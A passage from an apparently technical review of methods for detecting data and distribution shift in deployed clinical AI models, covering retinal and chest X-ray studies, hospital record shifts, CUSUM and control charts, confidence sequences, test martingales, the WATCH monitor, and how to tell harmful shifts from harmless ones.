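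Koch and colleagues also varied the strength of the quality shift by making lower-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to enter the live sample. Stronger shifts were easier to detect, and the classifier test lost less sensitivity than the other two tests when the shift was weaker. If the lower-quality images were those of adequate quality, even a factor of 5 raises their share from 40% to about 77%. The results therefore don't directly show how well the tests detect a rise of five or ten percentage points, which a clinic with an ageing camera might see.

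All three methods had false alarm rates of about 5% when they compared samples without any shift. That result may not carry over to a clinic that photographs both eyes. The collection has about four images per patient, so a random draw of 500 from the 26,150 test images would include only around 15 pairs from the same patient, while 500 consecutive images from the clinic would include 250 such pairs.

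### Patient mix and COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Kore and colleagues studied a real shift as well as simulated ones. Their 239,235 chest X-rays came from a three-site hospital group near Toronto and covered January 2016 to December 2020, including the arrival of COVID-19. They monitored a model for detecting 14 findings, which they had adapted to the hospitals using 10,000 images from early 2016.

The study compared 500 images from one period of about 30 days with 500 from a later one, and moved both periods forward through the archive. The data test combined image features with the model's outputs. It detected both the start and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

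Some delay was unavoidable with this design because, in the first weeks of the wave, most of a 30-day sample still came from before it. The second alarm also resulted from the design, because the reference period had moved into the wave by the time the wave ended. With a fixed reference period from 2019, the end of the wave might have stopped the first alarm rather than triggered a second.

The stable AUROC is weak evidence that the shift was harmless. The model could not have learned about COVID-19 from images taken in 2016, and an average over 14 findings can hide a serious decline in performance on one of them. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can also affect such labels, which could hide a loss of performance.

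The simulations replaced between 5% and 50% of the live sample with patients from one group, while the rest kept the usual mix. Each sample contained 4,000 images, and each comparison was run ten times. Replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the combined test to raise an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took about 30%.

These percentages exaggerate the change in the patient mix, because some of the replaced patients already belonged to the group being added. If a group makes up a share s of the reference data and its patients replace a fraction f of the live sample, the group's share rises by f(1 − s). The next table converts the results into changes in the patient mix, assuming half the original patients were men.

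| Group added | Share before | Live sample replaced when the test raised an alarm | Share after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 6% | 5% | 10.7% | 4.7 points |
| Aged over 65 | 62% | 30% | 73.4% | 11.4 points |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 69.9% | 12.9 points |
| Men | 50% | 40% | 70% | 20 points |

The older group's share had to rise by more than twice as many points as the younger group's, but not six times as many. The younger group's true threshold may be even lower, since 5% was the smallest replacement tested.

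Kore and colleagues first suspected that increases in rare groups are easier to detect. The formula partly supports this but can't explain all their results. An increase in inpatients, the largest class of patient, was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients, who made up only 19%. Some groups must be easier for the monitor to distinguish than others, but the researchers couldn't say why. They also raise a concern about fairness, since a monitor might warn a hospital later about a change that affects old patients than about one that affects young patients.

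The number of images mattered as much as the group. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when images of men replaced half the live sample. The COVID-19 experiment raised an alarm with the same sample sizes, so the pandemic must have changed the X-rays far more than any of these changes in the sex ratio did.

Performance measures were less sensitive than the data tests. Increasing the share of patients from one hospital site changed the average scores across all findings by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more, but they were noisy, and tracking 14 of them is demanding for staff.

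### Why the two studies reach such different sample sizes

The retinal and X-ray studies differ in the size of their shifts, their tests and their images. This makes it hard to generalize from the retinal study that 500 training and 500 test images are plenty, or from the X-ray study that 500 images are useless.

The size of the shift probably explains most of the gap. Koch and colleagues usually replaced the whole live population with one subgroup, while Kore and colleagues replaced at most half of it. In the retinal study, with 30 images, the test detected a change to only co-morbid patients 85% of the time. If co-morbid patients replaced a tenth of the live sample, the difference between the distributions would be a tenth as large and the test would need roughly 100 times as many images, or 3,000. That is close to the 4,000 in the X-ray study, and it is an underestimate, because the weaker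 shift would also be harder for a classifier to learn.

The tests also differed. Koch and colleagues trained a new classifier for each shift on both unshifted and shifted images, so it could learn whatever had changed. Kore and colleagues took their image features from an autoencoder that other researchers had trained to reconstruct X-rays from public collections. Because it was trained on X-rays in general, most of its 512 features may have had little to do with the shift being tested, and random variation in those features makes a real change harder to detect.

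Tests on a fixed representation can still detect a shift with few images if the shift is large and changes that representation. In the retinal study, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the outputs of the unchanged grading model detected the co-morbidity shift in every run with 100 test images. The same tests could not detect the shift to only Latin American patients, which the classifier detected after training on 2,000 images.

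The comparison reverses for sex. In the X-ray study, the test detected a 20-point increase in the share of men using 4,000 images and no training on live data. The retinal classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect a 40-point increase in the share of women. A chest X-ray shows the patient's build and breast tissue, so it probably reveals sex much more clearly than a photograph of the retina. The sample size for one kind of image is therefore a poor guide to the sample size for another, even for the same attribute and the same change in mix.

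A less important difference is that Koch and colleagues reported the number of detections, while Kore and colleagues reported p-values averaged over ten runs. For a simple test that compares two means, an average p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a detection rate of about 79%, so the two standards are roughly equivalent. The main weakness of averaging is that one unusual run out of ten can change the result a lot.

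Running both methods on both collections with the same fraction of patients replaced would distinguish between these explanations, but nobody has done so yet. Until then, a manufacturer that reads "500 images" in a study should check what fraction of the population the researchers replaced and whether the 500 includes training images. In the retinal study, 500 training and 500 test images added up to 1,000 live images, which the invented clinic would take 25 working days to collect.

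### Hospital records

Health records offer more natural shifts to study, because hospitals often know when a laboratory test or coding system changed. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its model uses 91 items, such as laboratory results and transfusions, to predict each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks.

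The researchers first used simulation to choose a monitor. They added random noise to some records and swapped features in others, then compared how well several data representations and statistical tests detected the changes. Maximum mean discrepancy on the model's outputs did best. They then tested this monitor on differences between real groups of patients. It detected shifts to younger age groups, with larger differences for younger patients, and shifts to patients admitted from nursing homes or acute care. It did not detect a change when the live data contained only one sex.

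The monitor compares only predicted risks, which may explain why it missed such an extreme change in the proportion of men and women. The model performed about equally well for both, and if its predictions for them are also similar, a test on the predictions has little to detect.

The laboratory changes are more informative because they actually happened. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP for heart failure and D-dimer for blood clots. The monitor detected both changes, which coincided with worse predictions for some patients. For those with respiratory disease, AUROC fell by 0.12. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. The monitor found no shift there, although a record of the test method would have revealed the switch.

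The monitor also detected a shift from community to academic hospitals but not the reverse. The size of the difference between two distributions doesn't depend on which comes first, so something else must have caused the asymmetry. The most likely cause is the model's representation, which differed between the two tests because the researchers trained the model on the first type of hospital each time. Detecting a shift in one direction therefore doesn't show that the monitor would detect the reverse shift.

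Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, because pooling the months diluted it. When they moved a 14-day window through the records, a shift appeared in April 2020, during the first wave. Kore and colleagues also found that COVID-19 was detectable without labels, but the two studies are not fully independent because they share several researchers, and two of the seven hospitals in the first study belong to the group that supplied the X-rays for the second.

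A change in coding rules provides another natural test. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, estimated the distribution of MIMIC-IV hospital records for each year from 2008 to 2019. They measured how much every pair of years differed and plotted the years as points, with similar years close together. Without using the model's performance, they found that the points formed two clusters, one from before the hospital adopted the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases and one from after.

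They also trained a separate model on each year's data to predict death in hospital, and tested it on every other year. Grouping the years by model performance gave clusters similar to the earlier ones, and a statistical test found a significant association between the two groupings.

The association is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because there are only 12 years and neighbouring years tend to resemble each other in both data and performance. Any two quantities that changed steadily over the period would probably split into early and late years, whether or not one caused the other. Each assigned year may also be off by one, because MIMIC-IV gives dates as three-year ranges. Since the analysis is retrospective and uses whole years, it can't show how many patients or weeks a monitor would have needed to detect the new codes.

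### Simulations with small samples

Many clinical AI systems process far fewer cases than a retinal screening programme. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* simulated drift in the output of a model that uses MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate a patient's tumour. The researchers divided the model's predictions among four clinical sites and inserted artificial values over 20% to 50% of each site's series. They ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on successive batches and repeated the simulation 500 times, for several drift strengths and batch sizes.

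They compared one monitor for all sites together with separate monitors for each site. The separate monitors used different reference data.

| Monitor and reference data | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, all sites pooled | 55% | 7% |
| Separate monitors, pooled reference | 90% | 35% |
| Separate monitors, each site's own validation cases | 86% | 14% |
| Separate monitors, each site's first live batch | 66% | 20% |
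| Separate monitors, pooled reference gradually adapted to the site | 82% | 21% |

The researchers ranked the monitors by F1, and all the separate monitors beat the pooled one. However, the ranking doesn't show a serious problem with false alarms. The false alarm rate should have been 5%, but it reached 35% for separate monitors with the pooled reference, probably because the sites had always differed from one another. If four such monitors ran independently, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 82% of rounds. Using each site's own validation cases as the reference kept most of the sensitivity and cut the false alarm rate to 14%, which is still nearly three times the target.

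The samples were tiny, so the exact figures are uncertain. One site had 11 reference cases, and a batch at a single site contained at most about 20 predictions. With samples of 11 and 20, the standard threshold for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is about 0.51. The test therefore raises an alarm only if the share of cases at or below some score differs between the two samples by about 51 percentage points or more. The simulation also inserted the artificial values directly into the model's predictions, so it shows whether a monitor detects changed predictions, but not whether a new MRI scanner would change them.

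Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, tested changes in the images themselves. Their model uses chest X-rays from Glasgow hospitals to check whether a feeding tube has reached the stomach. In a side experiment, they trained versions of it on a restricted group, such as patients aged 62 to 76, and then suddenly switched to X-rays from outside that group.

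Performance fell in all cases. When the manufacturer of the X-ray machine changed, the test's p-value fell from 0.41 to below 0.001, and it was also below 0.001 after the switch to younger or older patients. After the switch to X-rays from the emergency department, the average p-value fell only from 0.52 to 0.05, which is borderline. The starting values of 0.41 and 0.52 are reassuring, since p-values should average about 0.5 when nothing has changed.

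Drozdov and colleagues also found that manufacturer, age and department together accounted for about 20% of the variation in the network's internal features, although none of them indicates where the tube is. This may explain the sensitivity, because a monitor that compares these features could react strongly to a new machine. But a sudden and complete switch of manufacturer is close to the easiest case to detect. A hospital that replaces one of its 11 machines would change only a fraction of its images.

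### Shifts that nobody chose

Researchers can simulate only what their archive contains, and they usually clean the archive first. Kore and colleagues kept images from the ten most common X-ray machines and dropped those with incomplete records. Koch and colleagues required a readable image, a disease grade and the patient's sex and ethnicity. These filters make the experiments easier to interpret, but they exclude new equipment and missing data, two of the most common causes of problems after deployment.

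Drawing repeatedly from one archive also makes the results look more certain than they are. The retinal test set contained 2,555 images of co-morbid patients, so each draw of 500 used about a fifth of them, and different runs shared many images. A detection rate of 100% therefore means only that the test reliably detects the shift in these patients, and another hospital's co-morbid patients may have different diseases that are harder to recognise. Each of the two main imaging studies used a single collection, so neither shows how much detection rates vary between hospitals.

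Most simulated shifts are also at full strength from the first live image. In the invented clinic, an ageing camera might take six months to raise the share of poor images from 10% to 50%. A simulation can imitate this by replaying the archive in date order, raising the share of poor images a little each week, and counting the days until the alarm. Few published studies do this, so they report detection rates and sample sizes much more often than delays.

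Live use can reveal shifts that tests on a large archive miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 archived mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. The researchers later ran the system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without influencing care, and found a distribution shift that required a new threshold for flagging patients.

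Past shifts of this kind would make the best test cases for a monitor. Koch and colleagues recommend that researchers work with a manufacturer to try their methods on shifts that one of its deployed products has already encountered, before using the methods live. The manufacturer would know when the change began and would have many of the labels. The trial could then measure how long the monitor took to raise an alarm and whether the shift did any harm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detectable shifts from harmful ones.

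## Running checks continuously without too many false alarms

Most simulation studies measure how well a single check works, but a hospital repeats its checks every week or every day, and each one can raise a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate and nothing changes, a hospital that runs 52 independent weekly checks has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²) and should expect an average of 2.6.

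The checks usually aren't independent, because they share one reference sample. If that sample contains unusually few poor-quality images, many normal weeks in a row will look like a shift. The average is still 2.6 false alarms a year, but some hospitals will have none and others will have many in a row.

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each weekly test at a threshold of 0.05/52, or about 0.00096. This limits the chance of a false alarm during the year to 5%, but it can prevent a permutation test from ever raising an alarm. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001, which is above the threshold even if every live image is unreadable. The hospital would need at least 1,039 shuffles, and preferably many more. With 9,999, the test can raise an alarm even if up to eight shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one.

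The correction also makes the test less sensitive. To detect a rise in poor images from 10% to 15%, the hypothetical screening service would need about 1,500 examinations in each group instead of 686. Each week's test also ignores the results from earlier weeks, so ten slightly unusual weeks in a row are treated as no stronger evidence of a shift than one.

### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart plots a summary of the data over time, such as the weekly share of poor images, with limits around its normal range. Factories used these charts, as part of statistical process control, long before hospitals did. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* distinguishes "common-cause" variation, which is always present, from "special-cause" variation, which has a particular source that staff should look for. Either kind can temporarily lower performance, so staff need a statistical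 rule to tell them apart.

Suppose the screening service now also opens at weekends and examines 280 patients a week. If 10% of images are normally poor, the weekly share of poor images has a standard deviation of √(0.10 × 0.90/280), or 1.79 percentage points. The simplest chart raises an alarm when a week's share is more than three standard deviations from the mean, which in this case means below 4.6% or above 15.4%. If the weekly shares follow a bell curve, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 370 weeks. On average, the chart would take about two and a half weeks to detect a rise to 15%, but about six months to detect a rise to 12%.

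The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small shifts sooner because it adds up deviations from week to week. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, use two sums, one for increases and one for decreases:

S_high(i) = max(0, S_high(i − 1) + xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

S_low(i) = max(0, S_low(i − 1) + μ₀ − K − xᵢ).

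Here xᵢ is the value in week i, μ₀ is its normal mean, and K is the slack, the largest deviation the chart ignores. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold H. In a normal week the slack pulls both sums down, and the maximum stops them from falling below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset a later shift.

A common choice is a slack of 0.5 standard deviations and a threshold of 5. A rise in poor images from 10% to 15% is 5/1.79 = 2.79 standard deviations, so the upper sum grows by 2.79 − 0.5 = 2.29 each week.

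| Weeks since the rise to 15% | Upper sum, in standard deviations | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | No |
| 2 | 4.58 | No |
| 3 | 6.87 | Yes |

The chart raises an alarm in the third week, as it would at the clinic's old volume of 200 patients a week. The table assumes that exactly 15% of images are poor each week, but random variation will sometimes move the alarm to the second or fourth week. CUSUM is no faster than the simpler chart for a shift this large, but it detects a rise to 12% in about nine weeks, while the simpler chart takes six months.

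CUSUM also detects gradual shifts. Suppose the share of poor images rises by a quarter of a percentage point a week. For the first few weeks the deviation is smaller than the slack, so nothing accumulates. The sum then grows faster each week and passes the threshold in about the twelfth week, when 13% of images are poor.

Guan and colleagues also list the exponentially weighted moving average among the methods for detecting gradual change. It gives recent weeks the most weight by updating a running average zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁, where xᵢ is the value for week i and λ is between 0 and 1. A small λ makes the average smoother and better at revealing small shifts, but slower to react to large ones.

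The charted value can also summarise many features at once. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* describes a CUSUM on the maximum mean discrepancy between the cough recordings used to develop a model and later recordings. The researchers added up the relative changes between successive values instead of the values themselves. The drawback is that nothing accumulates if the discrepancy grows by less than the slack at every step, however large the discrepancy eventually becomes.

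### Average run length and detection delay

The average run length is the average number of checks until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed, because it then measures the time between false alarms, and short after a shift, because it then measures the detection delay.

When nothing has changed, independent weekly tests at the 5% level run for an average of 20 weeks before a false alarm. For the clinic's upper CUSUM, this average run length is about 930 weeks, or nearly 18 years, if the weekly shares follow a bell curve. Using the lower CUSUM as well halves the average. Even with an average of 930 weeks, there is about a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first year.

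A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. With a slack of 0.5, each standard deviation added to the threshold makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer but delays detection of a rise to 15% by less than half a week.

Prathapan and colleagues, half of them at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), measured this trade-off in simulations. In one, a daily performance measure with a standard deviation of 0.05 fell from 0.86 to 0.83, a drop of 0.6 standard deviations.

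| Threshold | Slack | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 26.5 days | 404 days |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 4 | 1 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5 | 1 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The long delays in the last two rows come mostly from a poor choice of slack. With a slack of 1, the sum still falls on average after a shift of 0.6 standard deviations, so the chart raises an alarm only after a run of extreme days. The usual advice is to set the slack to half the shift to be detected, here 0.3. By a standard approximation, a slack of 0.3 and a threshold of about 12 would give as few false alarms as the third row, with a delay of about 39 days instead of 184. A hospital that wants fewer false alarms should therefore usually raise the threshold rather than the slack.

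The researchers also tested CUSUM on real mammograms from women without cancer, at 100 examinations a day. Halfway through, they applied a filter that removed noise from the images, and the model's specificity rose from 0.837 to 0.876. With a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the chart detected the change after an average of 4.1 days, with an estimated 990 days between false alarms. An alarm can be useful even when specificity improves, because the same filter might also hide cancers. This experiment could not show whether it did, since none of the women had cancer.

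Their estimates of rare false alarms are less certain. With a slack of 1 and a threshold of 4, the estimated time between false alarms was 14,979 days, but each of the 1,000 simulated runs contained only 60 days before the change, so the estimate is based on about four false alarms. For hospitals that don't want to run such simulations themselves, Prathapan has presented AIM-CU, an FDA tool that chooses CUSUM settings from an acceptable false alarm rate and estimates the resulting detection delay.

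These calculations all assume the hospital knows the normal mean and standard deviation, but it has to estimate them from an initial period without a shift. Small errors matter because CUSUM adds them up. If the clinic estimates the normal share of poor images from four weeks of data, the estimate will typically be off by almost a percentage point. Suppose the true share is 11% and the estimate is 10%. That difference is 0.56 standard deviations, slightly more than the slack, so the sum tends to rise and causes a false alarm after about 30 weeks on average.

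Underestimating the standard deviation is an even bigger problem. The formula for the clinic's 1.79 points assumes that images are independent, but operators, cameras and patient groups may make some weeks worse than others. If the true standard deviation is one and a half times as large, the average time between false alarms on the upper sum falls from nearly 18 years to about 17 months. The clinic should therefore measure the variation between past weeks instead of relying on the formula alone.

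### Simulated monitoring in radiology

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, a paper mainly by FDA researchers, compares the three-standard-deviation chart with CUSUM on simulated streams of 100 images a day. The charts track the daily average of how similar each image's neural network features are to the average features of the reference images. For the first 30 days, up to 1% of images were of the wrong kind. The share then rose slightly for another 30 days.

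In one stream, the share of CT slices from the wrong viewing angle rose to 3–5%. CUSUM raised an alarm two days later. The simpler chart raised one on day 34, but most later days fell within its limits. In another stream, which was supposed to contain only chest X-rays, 2–4% of the images were other kinds of scan. CUSUM raised an alarm on the first day of the change, while the simpler chart did not clearly detect it. Averaging 100 images hid the few unusual ones, although the three-standard-deviation rule worked well on individual images.

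When the researchers added children's X-rays to a stream of adult ones, CUSUM again reacted quickly, but it had also raised false alarms before the change. They suggest that some of the children's X-rays closely resembled those of adults, which would explain missed detections better than early alarms. Another possible cause is that they set the chart's normal mean from the network's own training images. New adult images may differ slightly from those, and CUSUM would add up the difference every day.

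With only 30 days before each change, these streams are too short to show whether a chart would cause a false alarm every two months or every two years. The children's X-rays also came from a different collection, so the chart may have responded to the hospital or its equipment rather than to age. Most of the inserted images were of a kind that a detector for single images could find. The experiments don't show how quickly CUSUM would detect a subgroup shift.

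### Guarantees that hold at every check

The time between a CUSUM chart's false alarms depends on how the charted values vary. Other methods need weaker assumptions and limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff check the results.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment t. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value with a probability of 95% at one moment chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence contains the true value at every moment with a probability of at least 95%:

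P(|μ̂ₜ − μₜ| < wₜ for every t) ≥ 0.95,

where μₜ is the true average up to time t, μ̂ₜ is its estimate and wₜ is the margin. The margin is wider than in an ordinary interval, but it still shrinks as data accumulate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a version whose margin depends on how much the data have varied so far. They apply it to error rates, but the same bound works for any measurement between 0 and 1, including recorded image quality.

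Their rule raises an alarm when the lower bound on the live average exceeds an upper bound on the reference value by more than a chosen tolerance. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 reference examinations, and 10% of them have poor images. Using a standard inequality, the clinic can be 97.5% confident that the true share is below 11.4%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, it would raise an alarm once the lower bound on the live average exceeded 12.4%.

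This rule's weakness is that it averages over the whole period since monitoring began. If 10% of images are poor for a year and the share then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 48 weeks to reach 12.4%, even before allowing for the margin. The clinic could start a new sequence every three months, but it would have to divide its permitted chance of a false alarm among the sequences.

A test martingale measures evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. She starts with one unit of money. The odds are fair, so if the claim is true, her expected wealth after each bet equals her wealth before it. If her wealth grows large, the claim is probably false.

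In the clinic, the gambler could place a bet that multiplies her money by 1.5 after each poor image and by 0.944 after each good one. If 10% of images are poor, her average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1, so she should expect no profit. If 15% are poor, her money tends to grow by about 1.2% per examination and reaches 20 units after roughly 245 examinations.

If nothing has changed, the chance that her wealth ever reaches c units is at most 1/c. If the chance were higher, she could stop betting at c, and her expected wealth would exceed the one unit she started with, which is impossible in a fair game. Setting the alarm at 20 units therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, and setting it at 100 units limits that chance to 1%.

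The figure of 245 examinations is optimistic because the gambler knew the normal share exactly, chose the right bet and started betting when the shift began. If she had started a year earlier, she would have lost almost all her money before the shift and then needed about 47 weeks to reach 20 units. Practical methods avoid this by spreading the money over several bets or keeping some in reserve.

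Another solution, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, starts a new one-unit bet at every step and raises an alarm when the total value of all the bets reaches a threshold c. If there is no shift, the average time until a false alarm is at least c steps. CUSUM is closely related, because resetting its sum to zero is like dropping a losing bet and starting a new one. Both react faster to late shifts than a single bet does, but they limit only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

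### WATCH

A simple martingale raises an alarm at any change, including a harmless one. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, designed a monitor that adjusts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm only if it can't explain the data that way. It works as follows:

1. For each case, WATCH measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct answer. It therefore needs a label for every case it tests.
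2. It compares this error with the errors on the reference cases. If only 9 of 999 reference errors are larger, the case gets a p-value of about 0.01. When nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. It bets on the next p-value, for example that it will be small, using only the p-values seen so far.
4. A second martingale monitors the inputs alone. When its wealth passes a set level, WATCH trains a classifier to tell live inputs from reference inputs.
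5. WATCH uses the classifier to give more weight to reference cases that resemble the live data. If poor images rise from 10% to 15%, for instance, each poor reference image should get a weight of 1.5 and each good one 0.944. If the relation between input and answer is unchanged and the weights are right, the p-values are again evenly spread and the bets stop making money.
6. If the main martingale still passes its threshold, WATCH raises an alarm. It attributes the alarm to an extreme covariate shift if the second martingale has also detected a change, and to a concept shift if it hasn't.

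Prinster and colleagues tested a harmless shift on data from a US survey of medical spending by changing the mix of cases after the first 500 of 3,000. They repeated the experiment 200 times. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained at least 90% of the correct answers. On average, an unweighted martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and WATCH did not. With photographs, a slight brightness change triggered the unweighted martingale but not WATCH. WATCH did raise an alarm when the change was severe and affected 70% of the images.

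With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH detected concept shifts after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases on three datasets, while an earlier method that tracks errors directly took 537, 603 and 803. An unweighted martingale was just as fast as WATCH, so the weighting reduces unnecessary alarms but does not speed up detection. WATCH's advantage over the earlier method shrank when both controlled the average run length instead, with WATCH taking 102, 156 and 143 cases and the earlier method 111, 154 and 193.

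WATCH's false alarm guarantee assumes that the weights are exactly right. In practice a classifier estimates them, so an alarm may come from poor estimates rather than a real shift. The theory also allows each new case to depend on earlier cases but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a revision, after finding that the theorem was wrong without it. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

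The diagnosis in the last step can also be wrong. Both martingales might respond to a label shift, such as an outbreak of pneumonia, and WATCH would then report an extreme covariate shift.

The need for labels is a bigger obstacle in a hospital, where WATCH couldn't compute its p-values until the diagnoses were known. Prinster and colleagues leave trials in real healthcare settings to future work. A hospital without prompt labels could still use the input-based martingale, but it detects harmless shifts as readily as harmful ones.

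### Many signals and many sites

Monitoring several signals multiplies false alarms, just as repeating a test does. A hospital that runs 20 independent two-sided CUSUM charts, each with a false alarm about every 465 weeks, should expect a false alarm every 23 weeks. Raising the threshold on every chart from 5 to 8 standard deviations brings the interval across all 20 back to about 465 weeks. On the clinic's chart, this would delay detection of a rise to 15% by about 1.3 weeks.

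Luis and colleagues ran separate charts for each finding from two commercial chest X-ray tools, to detect both increases and decreases in positive outputs. They used a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which allows for changes in patients' age and sex. For each X-ray, a model first uses these to estimate the probability p of a positive output. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart adds ln(2/(1 + p)) for a positive output and ln(1/(1 + p)) for a negative one. If p is 0.10, a positive output adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If p is 0.30, a positive output adds 0.43, because it was more expected.

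The charts raised four alarms, three for one product and one for the other. Luis and colleagues had set each chart's false alarm rate to about 5% over the whole study, which accounts for repeated checks but not for the number of charts. There were 80 charts, covering 20 findings per product in both directions, so chance alone would produce about four alarms on average. The researchers acknowledge that some of their alarms may be due to chance.

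Splitting data into separate charts can also hide a common trend. The same team recorded how often four clinicians at one hospital accepted the AI's findings. In a joint analysis, agreement increased over ten sessions, but none of the individual clinicians' CUSUM charts crossed its limits.

A company that serves several hospitals has to balance the same risks. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* simulates four sites and calculates each p-value from 1,000 random resamples. Resampling makes the p-values more reliable for small batches, but it doesn't correct for the number of batches or sites.

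They also calculated a severity score, the share of sites whose monitors raise an alarm on the same batch. When each site used its own validation cases as the reference, the false alarm rate per site was 14%. If false alarms at the four sites were independent, at least one site would have a false alarm in 45% of rounds, but two or more would in only 10%. Waiting for alarms at two sites would therefore prevent most false alarms, but it would also miss a faulty scanner at a single hospital. The company could instead respond at once when several sites raise an alarm together, and apply a stricter test, such as a higher CUSUM threshold, when only one does.

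## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels

A control chart can limit false alarms, but it doesn't show whether a real shift has made the system less accurate. Kore and colleagues' chest X-ray monitor, for example, detected the arrival of COVID-19 while the model's AUROC barely changed. Labels would show whether accuracy had fallen, but they often come too late. Researchers have therefore tried to use live inputs and outputs, together with labelled reference data, to estimate the harm. Each method assumes that something has stayed the same since validation, and can fail badly if it hasn't.

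### A shift with no effect on the model

Badea and colleagues constructed a shift that a monitor could detect but that could not change the model's predictions. They used two public neural networks that reduce a chest X-ray to 1,024 internal features and then combine these into 18 outputs, one for each finding, such as an enlarged heart. The last step is a simple formula,

z = Wh + b,

where h is the list of features, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and z is the list of raw outputs, which the model converts to probabilities. Adding a change δ to the features gives W(h + δ) + b, which equals the original z whenever Wδ = 0.

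Suppose a much smaller model has two features and the single output z = 2h₁ + h₂. An image with features 1 and 3 has an output of 5. Adding 1 to the first feature and subtracting 2 from the second gives 2 and 1, and the output is still 5. If every image changed this way, both features would have new averages, but no prediction would change.

With 1,024 features and 18 outputs, at least 1,006 independent directions of change in the features have no effect on any output. Badea and colleagues applied changes of this kind to each network's features, in three sizes. They compared altered and unaltered samples of 200 cases, using an approximate version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests and the output monitor in none. The largest change in any output was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Measured by MMD, the shifts were within the range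 that the researchers found for ordinary changes to the images.

A hospital that switched off the model in response to these alarms would have lost a tool that worked exactly as before.

Seven of the 18 outputs in the study were effectively constant, although each nominally corresponds to a disease. A hospital that tests all 18 with a Bonferroni correction therefore uses a stricter threshold to account for seven outputs that can never reveal a shift.

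### Changed images and different measures of harm

Badea and colleagues next altered the images themselves in ten ways, such as changing the brightness, blurring, rotating, adding noise and covering the centre, each at three strengths. Across these 30 conditions and two networks, the feature monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. On unaltered images, both had false alarm rates of 3–7%.

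In a typical condition, about 87% of the change in the features (measured as squared distance) lay in directions that cannot affect the outputs for the five findings studied. The other 13% is far more than the 0.5% that a random direction would produce, so blurring or darkening an image tends to move the features in directions that can affect those outputs.

The researchers then tested which signals could predict harm, measured mainly as the rise in the Brier score when they altered a set of 2,000 images. For each signal, they fitted a simple formula to nine of the ten kinds of change on one network, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind on the other network. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the average harm from the nine kinds. The change in the mean predicted probability was the best signal, with an average error of 0.0068 against 0.0148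 for the baseline. That error is still about an eighth of the networks' Brier score on unaltered images, which was about 0.056.

The ranking changed with the measure of harm. The table gives each signal's error divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the signal had a lower error than the baseline.

| Signal | Rise in Brier score | Loss of AUROC | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean predicted probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
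| Change in mean raw output | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on predicted probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on internal features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every raw output for a finding rises by the same amount, the predicted probabilities rise and calibration may suffer, but the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Noise can scramble the ranking while barely changing the average probability. The good result for the Brier score also arises partly because the signal and the score use the same predicted probabilities.

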